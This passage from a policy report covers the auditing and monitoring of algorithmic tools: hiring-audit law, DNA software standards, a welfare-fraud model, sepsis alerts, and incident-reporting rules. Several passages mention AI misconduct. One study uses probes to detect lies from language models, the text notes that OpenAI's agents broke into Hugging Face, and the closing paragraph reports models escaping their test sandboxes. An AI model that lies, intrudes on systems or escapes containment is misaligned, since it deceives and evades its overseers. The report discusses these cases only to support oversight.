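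Some companies still made large claims. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. Gerchick and colleagues studied the documents, not the tools, so some of the tools behind these poor audits may be fair, but a job applicant cannot tell which.

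### Why a missing audit proves little

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), looked at the law from a job seeker's side. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses.

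The other 253 employers may not have been breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. It may also have chosen to hide a report. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because they do not know who has to. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

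One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. This effect of the law would not show up in a count of audits. Applicants for those jobs avoided an unaudited tool, which could help or hurt them depending on how the human recruiters behave.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios in over half of their audits, but the two figures are closer than they look, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an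 audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

An employer with a bad audit result may be legally safer not publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the applicant's lawyers. Federal agencies have since lost interest in such cases, but private lawsuits remain possible.

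The city has done little to change that calculation. A state audit in December 2025 found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), although WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency now has more money and staff. A simple amendment would help more than extra inspectors. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it did not need one, anyone could see which employers had broken the law by filing neither.

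### What access, data and computing power buy

Local Law 144 does not entitle auditors to any particular level of access, and auditors have complained of trouble getting data they needed. Suppliers usually resist on the grounds that access would expose trade secrets or personal information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that how much access an auditor should insist on depends on the question the audit is meant to answer.

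The researchers represented the auditor by a "probe", a neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's access to the model, its data and its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw numerical score behind the output and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps in its calculation. Data meant the number of questions the auditor could put to the model or, for the third task, the number of recorded exchanges to learn from. Computing power meant the size of the probe. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

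The probe's first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, much as a bias audit does. The second was to detect cheating, where a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The third was to detect lies in language models' output. Detection scores in the table run from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Task | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
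|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap between groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Useful up to about 100 questions |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First hidden layer added 0.13, later ones almost nothing | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

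A larger probe also reduced the error in the first task, by 0.02 to 0.10, but it did little for the other two.

The first result makes sense because a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor needs many outputs but can mostly do without the model's inner workings. A supplier of hiring software therefore has a weak case for refusing a bias audit to protect its source code, since the auditor can instead ask for two years of scores, along with each applicant's sex and race.

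But this assumes that the outputs are genuine. In the second task, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many questions they asked or how large a probe they used. Seeing the hidden layers helped because they carry traces of the input that actually produced the answer. An auditor of a hiring tool may be able to avoid the problem more easily by taking the scores from the employer's own records instead of from the supplier and checking that rejected applicants received the scores on file.

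In some cases, one resource could partly replace another. For detecting lies, 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layer gave a score of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer gave 0.92. Combining 3,000 transcripts with access to one hidden layer raised the score to 0.98. A regulator could use results like these to negotiate, accepting more records from a company that won't give access to its model's internals. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify the full set of resources for each purpose, not just access.

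Their exact figures should not go into any rulebook yet. The first two tasks used small models trained on artificial data with five features. The researchers knew the right answers and could train the probe on more than a thousand similar models, whereas a real auditor often has only one model and doesn't know the right answers. Every applicant in the simulation also belonged to a known group, so the study did not test the effect of the missing data that spoils so many New York audits. The third task used full-sized language models, but the probe was trained on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data or access sometimes made it worse. A different auditing method might also do better than the probe with the same resources.

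Access remains hard to get even after a serious failure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. Gerchick and colleagues favour a compromise in which the company hosts the model and lets auditors run any test they like without copying it. This would also suit the welfare office, since its supplier could keep its code private and the auditor could still find out what happens when a claimant changes address.

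### Standards that ask too little

An auditor with good access and data still needs criteria that a tool could fail. US crime laboratories must validate DNA software before using it in casework. Since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set out what that validation should include, but it leaves out criteria that the software could fail. Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five validation reports from four laboratories, more than 280 pages in all. On a lenient reading, all five complied, but the researchers found weak testing at every stage.

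These were the laboratories' own studies, so they are better evidence about standards than about independent auditors. Only one of the five reports includes a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three were written before it existed. Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard as permissively as possible, to find out how little a laboratory could do and still comply, and an official assessor might be stricter. But older reports already met the standard, which suggests that it required nothing new.

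One weakness was that testing could overlook user error. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a DNA sample, and a wrong number can distort the result. Two of the laboratories tested the software with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In a New York City study that used analysts' own estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The standard requires laboratories to evaluate what the user enters and, separately, to address accuracy. A laboratory can meet both requirements without measuring how accurate the software is when an analyst enters the wrong number.

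The reports also seldom stated in advance what would count as a failure. Maryland's state police found that the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample and missed up to 16% of those who had, and concluded that it had performed "as expected". Other reports called wrong results "not unexpected". None of the five used the errors to rule out particular kinds of sample, though doing so was supposed to be the main purpose of the exercise. The number of samples tested also varied widely. To check whether the software gives consistent answers when run twice, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples of different kinds.

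A study can comply with the relevant standards and still be poor, but a judge may take compliance as a sign of quality. In the federal case *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results. A defendant would then have to explain to the same court why compliance doesn't show that the study is good.

Jin and colleagues trace much of the trouble to verbs such as "consider" and "address" and to undefined words such as "sufficient". They recommend that standards state who must do what, the minimum work required and the steps in between. At the welfare office, an auditor could satisfy a rule that they "shall consider errors by age" with a single reassuring sentence. A better rule would require the auditor to sample at least 1,000 honest claimants in each age group, report the share flagged, and compare it with a limit the office had already published.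 Professional bodies may object that fixed numbers suit some offices badly, but they could let an office choose its own limit if it publishes the limit before the test.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

To count as independent under Local Law 144, an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it must not work for the employer or the supplier or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not cover fees, so an employer or a supplier can choose the auditor, pay for the work and decide whether to hire the same auditor again the next year.

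An auditor can please a client without lying, because the rules leave plenty of room for choice. Suppose an employer's own records give Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.74, and records pooled with other employers give 0.86. New York City allows an audit on either basis, as long as the employer contributes its records to the pool. An auditor that wants another contract will probably choose the pooled records, which make the employer look better.

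It is hard to measure how often auditors are lenient. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may not have published the audits their tools failed. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution, where both regulated companies and their outside auditors have reported false data.

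The most familiar remedy is accreditation, in which an official body would license auditors and could withdraw the licence. That should get rid of random numbers passed off as evidence and impact ratios above 1, which look like failures of competence. It would do less about an honest and capable firm that always gives its client the benefit of the doubt, unless the licensing body regularly repeated a few of the firm's audits from the original data. AI auditing also has few settled training courses or standards to base a licence on.

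Random assignment addresses the auditor's financial incentive more directly. A regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors and pick one at random for each audit, and the employer would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The employer could no longer shop around for a favourable opinion, and the auditor would gain nothing by giving one. But a randomly chosen firm may know little about the tool or may have advised its supplier, and with only a dozen or so firms in the market, the regulator would often have to pick again. We can't tell from New York's experience whether random assignment would work, because employers there have always chosen their own auditors.

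A public archive would be the cheapest of these measures. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency in a standard format before they use the tool, and that the agency keep every version online. Nobody could then replace last year's figures without others noticing, and researchers would not need hundreds of hours to find the audits. The archive should also include audits that clients never publish. An auditor could register each job on the day it signs the contract, listing the tool and the criteria, so that people could see a year later if the result was missing.

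New York could start the archive now with its existing staff and use it to see which auditors never report a low ratio. Assigning auditors at random would require someone to run the process, perhaps a board that supervises auditors. It is worth doing first for welfare and court tools, because claimants and defendants cannot avoid them by going elsewhere, as job applicants sometimes can.

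## Monitoring a tool while it is in use

An audit describes how a tool performed on the cases the auditor examined. If the welfare office's tool passes an audit in March and the benefit rules change in June, the result may no longer hold. Suppose the office has closed the gap between age groups and started using the tool, with the same figures as before: 100,000 claims a year, 5,000 flags and a precision of 20%.

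### What to record

For every claim, flagged or not, the office should store the score, the threshold, the model version and the inputs the tool used. Caseworkers later correct addresses and incomes, so inputs reconstructed afterwards may differ from the originals. For each flagged claim, the office should also record who reviewed it, how long they took, what they decided and why, and whether the decision was overturned on appeal. It should keep age, sex and similar details in a separate file that reviewers can't see, and use them to calculate error rates by group.

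Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an office whose appeals take nine months, because the office could delete the inputs before learning whether the system flagged a case correctly.

### How a tool loses accuracy

Drift is a change in the people, data or surroundings that makes a tool less accurate than when it was tested. *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a call for evidence from FDA, the US medical-device regulator, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure among the causes. At the welfare office, a new online form might leave a field blank, or fraudsters might learn which answers lead to an investigation and stop giving them. The blank field would show up in the inputs the same day. The change in fraudsters' behaviour might barely alter the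 inputs as a whole, and the office would see it only in the results of investigations.

A sudden change in the number of alerts is often the first sign of a problem. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first weeks of COVID-19, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

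The office can watch for this with a control chart, which shows how far a figure normally varies by chance. In an average week the tool flags about 96 of 1,920 claims, and chance alone will rarely take that below 67 or above 125. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) points out that control charts come from manufacturing, where data are more uniform. The office would therefore have to allow for seasonal changes in who claims. The flags could also become less accurate while their number stays steady.

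### What it takes to notice a fall in precision

Suppose precision falls from 20% to 15%. To detect that by comparing two periods, the office needs enough flagged claims with known outcomes in each. The usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two precisions, 0.20 and 0.15. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 claims in each period.

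The tool produces 900 flags in just over nine weeks. To detect a fall to 10%, the office would need only about 200 flags in each period, or two weeks' worth. But claimants under 25 account for about 1,000 flags a year, so the office would need nearly 11 months of flags after the change to detect a fall from 20% to 15% among them.

Outcomes also arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier result that should correlate with the final one, such as five-day survival for a tool that predicts survival at 30 days. The office could use reviewers' first decisions in the same way and correct the figures once appeals are over.

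Missed fraud is harder to measure, because a random review of 500 unflagged claims would find only about five cases. With so few cases, the true number of missed frauds for the year could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 2,200. To detect a doubling of the fraud rate among unflagged claims from 1% to 2%, the office would have to review about 2,300 of them in each period.

It can't skip these reviews, though. If it retrains the tool only on claims the tool flagged, the tool will get better at finding the kinds of fraud it already finds, but not other kinds. Employers have a worse version of this problem, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed unless they hire some who scored low.

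At the earlier price of £60 for an hour's check, a modest programme would cost about £118,000 a year.

| Task | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the reason and outcome for every flag | 5,000 flags, two minutes each | £10,000 |
| Review some flagged claims again, without seeing the first decision | 500 claims | £30,000 |
| Review random unflagged claims | 1,000 claims | £60,000 |
| Analyse the results | 300 hours | £18,000 |

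The tool finds 1,000 frauds worth £1,500 each and costs £300,000 in checks, which leaves £1.2 million. Monitoring would cost about a tenth of that. The random reviews would recover perhaps £16,000 by finding ten or eleven frauds, but they would mean checking about 990 honest people. The office should pay those people on time while it checks them.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

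Suppose a hospital tool raises alerts for 100 patients, 20 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors' early treatment prevents 10 of those 20 cases. The hospital's records then show only 10 correct alerts, so the tool's precision appears to be 10% when it is really 20%. A manager who knew only the lower figure might switch off a tool that was helping patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect and proposed a correction. They estimate how far the tool has changed the overall rate of bad outcomes, divide that by the share of patients with an alert, and subtract the result from the observed precision. In the example, the tool lowered the rate by one percentage point and 10% of patients had an alert, so the correction adds ten points and brings precision back to 20%.

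The method worked well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between patients. It also covers only tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient. A more direct method is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and see what happens to them, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

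Alerts can also bias an evaluation in the tool's favor. Researchers often identify sepsis from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The patient then counts as a sepsis case, and the alert counts as correct.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known failure of monitoring in this field involves a sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of hospital records software. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They checked the model's scores, updated every 15 minutes, against actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019.

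| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

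Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, which is little use to the doctors. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

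Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one.

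This is an improvement, but staff would still respond to three to seven patients without sepsis for each one with it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had tuned the model first, and the study did not measure whether using the model saved lives.

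By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled independent tests of Epic's models and found that three, including the first sepsis model, fell short of the vendor's figures. The model that predicts a patient's deterioration roughly matched them, with an average AUC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80.

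### Which hospitals test their tools

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them on their own patients. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and of those, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota report on an analysis by Nong and colleagues. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals that built their own tools were more likely to test them than those that used their records supplier's. Hospitals may assume that the supplier has done the testing, which the sepsis model shows is not enough.

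In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI tested models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias, and 79% monitored models after launch, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). These figures look much better, but they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. A fairer measure of progress is the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy, which rose from 63% to 71% in a year. The table gives the shares for all or most models in 2024.

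| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| With Epic's records software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| With another supplier's | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are less likely to use these models, but those that do probably have fewer people who can test them. In a survey sent to the person at each hospital who knew most about its computer systems, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. Only about half of hospitals replied, and a "yes" about testing could mean anything from a year of careful tracking to a single brief check.

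*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, but it does not report how many tested it.

### What regulators require after a tool is on sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect the makers of medical devices, require studies of some devices after sale and order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. Manufacturers must report certain incidents, but they have no general duty to tell the FDA each year how accurate an AI device is in hospitals. The FDA advises in draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, that manufacturers "should have" a plan for monitoring performance. In a 2025 call for evidence, the agency acknowledged that the usual tests on past data are not designed to predict how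 a device will perform in practice, and asked what should trigger a closer evaluation.

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers told the FDA that existing quality rules, such as those on handling complaints, were enough. That seems too optimistic for prediction tools, because people are unlikely to complain about an alert that never came. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association told the FDA that gaps remained in monitoring after sale. Evidence of benefit is also thin, as Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

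Some clinical software is outside the FDA's device rules altogether. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
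3. It supports or gives recommendations to a professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four criteria. A sepsis score probably fails the fourth if nurses see only a number and have only minutes to act. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. Tools for billing or for predicting missed appointments are generally not medical devices, though a hospital that double-books patients it expects to be absent can make some of them wait longer for care.

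The EU AI Act goes further on paper. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their working lives. Deployers will have to monitor each system according to its instructions and report risks to the provider. A provider with a hundred customers could then spot a fault that each customer would mistake for bad luck. However, the Act doesn't specify a sample size, and a plan that relied on customers to volunteer reports of problems would miss the same errors that complaints miss.

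### When reviewers correct a tool and when they defer to it

Human reviewers sometimes catch a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they also had the caller's account and the family's history.

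*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The tendency to accept a computer's answer is called automation bias.

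Explaining a model's predictions may not help clinicians much when the model is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with predictions from a model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and images showing what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce that drop.

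These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they suggest that review works best when reviewers have information the tool lacks and form their own view before they see its answer. The welfare office could hide the score and mix in unflagged claims, as DWP does. It could also have reviewers write down what the payslips show before deciding.

The override rate is a useful check on reviewers. At 20% precision, careful staff should clear about 4,000 of the 5,000 flagged claims. If they clear only 3,000, they have upheld 2,000 flags, and at least 1,000 of those claimants are honest. An office that counts upheld flags as correct, as DWP does, would report 40% precision. The budget includes 500 second reviews for this reason. The office can also keep adding files with known answers to reviewers' caseloads, as it did before launch.

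### Who can switch a tool off

Somebody has to be able to stop the tool without waiting for the next committee meeting. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and caused spurious warnings. The hospital had a committee in charge of clinical AI that could make this decision.

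Responsibility is often less clear. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals hold more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter hold four accountable. Having several groups helps in finding faults, but each may leave the decision to stop using a model to another. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, is recruiting hospitals to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use and plans to work with the FDA. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

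US federal agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs poorly, but OMB lets them decide what counts as poor performance. The welfare office could decide before launch what results would make it stop using its tool, and give one named official the power to stop it.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in a week | Below 67 or above 125 | Look for the cause the same day |
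| Precision in the last 900 settled flags | Below 17.5% | Test the tool again on recent claims |
| Precision in the last 900 settled flags | Below 15% | Stop acting on flags |
| Honest people flagged in any age group | Above 5% | Stop acting on flags for that group |
| Files with known answers | Reviewers uphold more than one wrong flag in ten | Pause rejections and retrain reviewers |

The warning level of 17.5% would rarely cause a false alarm, since a tool still at 20% would fall below it in only about 3% of such samples. The official should not be someone whose bonus depends on savings from fraud detection. A caseworker who sees something obviously wrong, such as a flag on every claim from one street, should be able to pause the flags for a day without asking permission.

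An outside authority can also order a stop, but usually with less information and later, since the office using the tool will know about a sudden change weeks before any authority does. Under the AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules will have to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and a market surveillance authority will be able to order the provider to do so.

The office also needs a fallback if it is to switch the tool off. It could go back to having experienced caseworkers pick files by eye, but it would then miss another 300 frauds a year. If it has since let those caseworkers go, the official will be under pressure to leave a failing tool running.

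## Reporting and investigating failures

Monitoring can show that a tool has started making more mistakes. Someone then has to find the cause, tell the people affected and check whether the same fault affects other users of the tool.

### From a complaint to a correction

Suppose a neighbouring welfare office runs the same fraud tool on the same number of claims, but without the weekly alarm. Its new online form leaves out the question about when claimants moved into their homes, and the tool counts the blank field as a sign of fraud. For six weeks it flags 176 claims a week instead of 96, and the 480 extra people are all honest. Forty complain, and caseworkers clear them one at a time.

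| Step | What it takes here | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that all forty complaints involve the new form | A caseworker, an appeals officer, an auditor, an advice charity or a journalist |
| Preserve records | Copy the model, threshold, inputs and scores before anyone repairs the form | The official in charge of the tool, or a regulator or court that can order it |
| Notify | Tell the supplier, the responsible authority and the people flagged | The office or the supplier, though a claimant can also complain to an authority |
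| Investigate | Fill in the missing dates and score the claims again | The office, the supplier, an audit office or a regulator |
| Publish | Give the cause, the number of people affected and the remedy | Whoever investigated, unless a contract or the law forbids it |
| Correct similar tools | Check every other customer's form for the same fault | The supplier, or an authority that can order it to act |

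The office should copy its records before it repairs anything. Even with a working form, the tool would have flagged about 460 honest people in those six weeks. If the office kept the inputs, it can rescore all 1,056 flagged claims and see which 480 drop below the threshold. Otherwise, it can estimate from the jump in flags how many people the fault affected, but it can't identify them among the roughly 940 honest people who were flagged.

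The last step usually depends on the supplier, because customers rarely know who else uses the tool. A supplier might prefer to fix each customer's copy quietly. A legal duty to report would make that harder, but most such duties cover only certain products and kinds of harm.

### Duties to report

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | The reporting article requires nothing |
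| California's SB 53, most advanced models | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police if danger is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| US medical-device rules | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases | FDA | Most reports, without patients' names, in a searchable database |

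The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report harm as soon as they establish that their system probably caused it. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It doesn't need their permission, so the rule should not delay an urgent repair. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the European Commission.

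The start date of the EU AI Act's reporting duty is confusing. Under *Article 113*, most of the Act, including the reporting article, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which hiring, credit and welfare tools are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A provider could therefore argue, probably correctly, that it has no high-risk system to report on before then.

Some industries will have narrower reporting duties under the AI Act because they already report under other laws. Medical device makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In finance, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what would still require a separate report.

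SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced general models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three triggers for reporting: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they can't read what companies file because the reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

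American device rules require the most disclosure. They also require hospitals to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused, so the agency does not depend entirely on the manufacturer for reports.

### Harms that trigger no report

The table applies these rules to five failures, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk duties are in force.

| Failure | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US device rules |
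|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare tool flags 4,000 honest people a year, as its tests predicted | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| A faulty form makes it flag another 480 | Report only if this breaches a duty protecting rights | No report | No report |
| A hiring score is no better than chance | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| A lender's score unlawfully turns down women | Report | No report | No report |
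| A patient dies after a sepsis alert fails | EU device rules apply instead | No report | Report if the software is a device and someone suspects a link |

A one-day delay does not seriously harm anyone's health or property, so the 480 extra flags could count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act only if they breached fundamental-rights duties. A data-protection authority might find that they did, since the tool treated a gap in the office's own form as evidence against the claimant. That argument is harder to make for the other 4,000 people. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning", and a tool that makes as many mistakes as its tests predicted has arguably had neither, so the harm to this larger group is less likely to need a report.

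A numerical threshold for reporting would close much of this gap. The law could require a report whenever a single fault wrongly flags more than, say, 100 people, or when precision falls below the minimum the office set before launch. Offices with poor monitoring would still miss some faults, but they could no longer dismiss a fault because each person lost only a day.

### Incident databases

Voluntary databases cover failures that nobody has a duty to report. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a news story or other public account. Editors review the submissions and group accounts of the same event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to find and sort news articles for its AI Incidents Monitor. An office can use both to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere before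 it tests its own tool.

The number of entries can't show how often tools fail, because it depends on three things:

entries = tools in use × share that fail × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose 1,000 welfare tools are in use, 10% fail in a year and 20% of the failures make the news, so the database gains 20 entries. The next year 2,000 tools are in use, 5% fail and 40% of the failures make the news, so it gains 40. The number of new entries has doubled even though the failure rate has halved. Government registers have gaps, so nobody knows how many tools are in use, and nobody can know what share of failures make the news without finding the unreported ones. Entries also vary in scale, as one might cover a single wrongful arrest and another the 30,000 Dutch parents wrongly accused on the basis of a welfare algorithm.

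Device reports have the same weakness even though they are compulsory, and the FDA warns against using them to calculate rates. For the most advanced models, the number of known incidents depends largely on which companies choose to disclose them. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models escaping their test environments, and cautioned that other developers may have had them too. Meta has since disclosed an incident of its own.

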